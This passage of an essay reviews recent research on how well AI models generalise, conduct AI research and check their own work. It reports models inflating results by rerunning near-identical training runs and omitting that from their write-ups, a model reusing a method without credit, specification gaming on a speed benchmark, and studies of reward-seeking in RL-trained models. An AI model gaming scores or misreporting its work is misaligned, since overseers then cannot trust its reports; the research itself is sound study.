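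Zhao and colleagues support their account with a mathematical limit. If each answer has an error between 0 and 1, the limit is roughly

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + 2Δ + a term that shrinks with more training examples

Here Δ measures how much the new cases differ from the training cases, from 0 for the same distribution to 1 for no overlap. The formula's upper limit on the error rate rises with Δ, but the actual error rate may not. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least 100%, which no model can exceed, so experiments are needed to find out whether a model fails on very different material.

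Those experiments may not tell us much about large models. Training on only three pairs of operations gives a model little evidence that the operations can be combined freely, while a large model's training data describes thousands of procedures, many of them in combination. Zhao and colleagues reply that the pattern was similar in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They also saw the same trends when they fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion on the puzzles.

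That reply is only partly convincing. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on mathematics can damage other abilities, so fine-tuning a larger model on a few letter puzzles may create some of the narrowness that the test measures. The companies behind the leading models also don't publish their training data, so outside researchers can't measure how much a new task differs from that data.

The models also learned the missing operations quickly once examples of them made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. A hospital could likewise add a few examples when it starts using a new form, but it couldn't do this for a kind of error that nobody has noticed yet.

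### Research without a quick score

In research, the content is new and there may be no agreed standard for when a problem is solved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and had to beat a strong existing method. The models could score their ideas, but each score required a training run that used a lot of computing.

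GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both models nevertheless reported larger improvements than they had found. They repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If a method has no effect but scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 mentioned its repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up.

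Both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, according to their records. Fable 5 described some of the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). A model can therefore recognise that a result is unreliable and still report it, much as some models reviewing papers identified a flawed experiment and chose it anyway.

Newer models were probably trained on text about SDPO, but still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method, without saying where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Even Fable 5, when given the paper, fell short of the original result, so having the idea was evidently not the only difficulty.

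Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The researchers wanted expert judges because ordinary peer review is inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

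Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. But a second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems.

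These scores understate how well the agents checked their own work. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they could have paid for better experiments.

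In these projects, acting on an error was harder than finding it was for the reviewer. A wrong total takes a minute to correct, but an unsuitable dataset can mean starting again. A test that counts only reported errors would not measure this difference.

Models do better at research when a program can score each attempt quickly, though they may also exploit the score, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. In one such task, an agent changes a neural network to minimize the time it takes to learn to classify small images with 94% accuracy on one graphics processor. The title of a report on this task, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes Claude Fable 5 as leading in both the speed contest and specification gaming.

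Mathematics has a score that is much harder to exploit. Researchers can translate a proof into a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones. Models have settled famous open problems in mathematics, some with machine-checked proofs. In theoretical computer science, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008.

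These successes make it hard to argue that models can only repeat procedures from their training data. They are weaker evidence that a model can check its work without help. A model with a proof checker can fail a thousand times and still succeed, because it needs only one valid proof and the checker rejects invalid ones every time. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

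### What varied training rewards

Training on more kinds of task is an obvious way to teach a more general skill. A model that has to check tables, proofs, contracts and computer programs can't rely on a trick that works only for tables. But it could learn more than one general strategy instead.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks.

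Training on more kinds of task reduces the share of rewards that a narrow trick can earn. Suppose training rewards 10,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn at most 1,000 of those rewards. If the attempts were spread over 1,000 kinds, it could earn at most ten. A strategy that works on every task could earn all 10,000 in either case.

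Checking the work is one strategy of this sort. Another is *reward-seeking*, in which the model tries to predict what the scorer will reward and produces that. The two look the same when the scorer rewards only finding genuine errors, but a reward-seeking model has an incentive to invent complaints when the scorer favors long, critical reviews. More varied tasks therefore don't guarantee better checking, and could strengthen reward-seeking if enough of the scorers reward complaints without verifying them.

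An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the tasks must be. The model was meant to make the argument precise rather than to prove it, and real training may behave differently.

A model might also learn the language of checking without either strategy. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a trait can spread because it happens to accompany success. In its simulation, a program chooses among 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts, and the chance of a reward depends only on an action's hidden quality:

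chance of reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−αz))

where *z* is the quality and α sets how strongly it matters. The trait isn't in the formula, but better actions are more likely to have it, so rewarding them can make the trait more common too. Phrases such as "let me check that" could spread in the same way if a model's better solutions tend to contain them, even when no check follows.

There is some evidence of reward-seeking in a large model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the example of a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. To find out what a language model had learned, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each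 one that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a course project by a researcher writing as vigji, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This doesn't refute the result for o3, since it was a course project on a different model. The two models' training may have differed in amount, variety or scoring.

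The same method could test whether a model that reviews papers is checking for errors or seeking reward. Researchers could teach the model that its grader prefers reviews with many complaints, while the journal wants only genuine errors reported, and then give it a paper with no errors. A model that had learned to check would report nothing, while a reward-seeking model would still make complaints.
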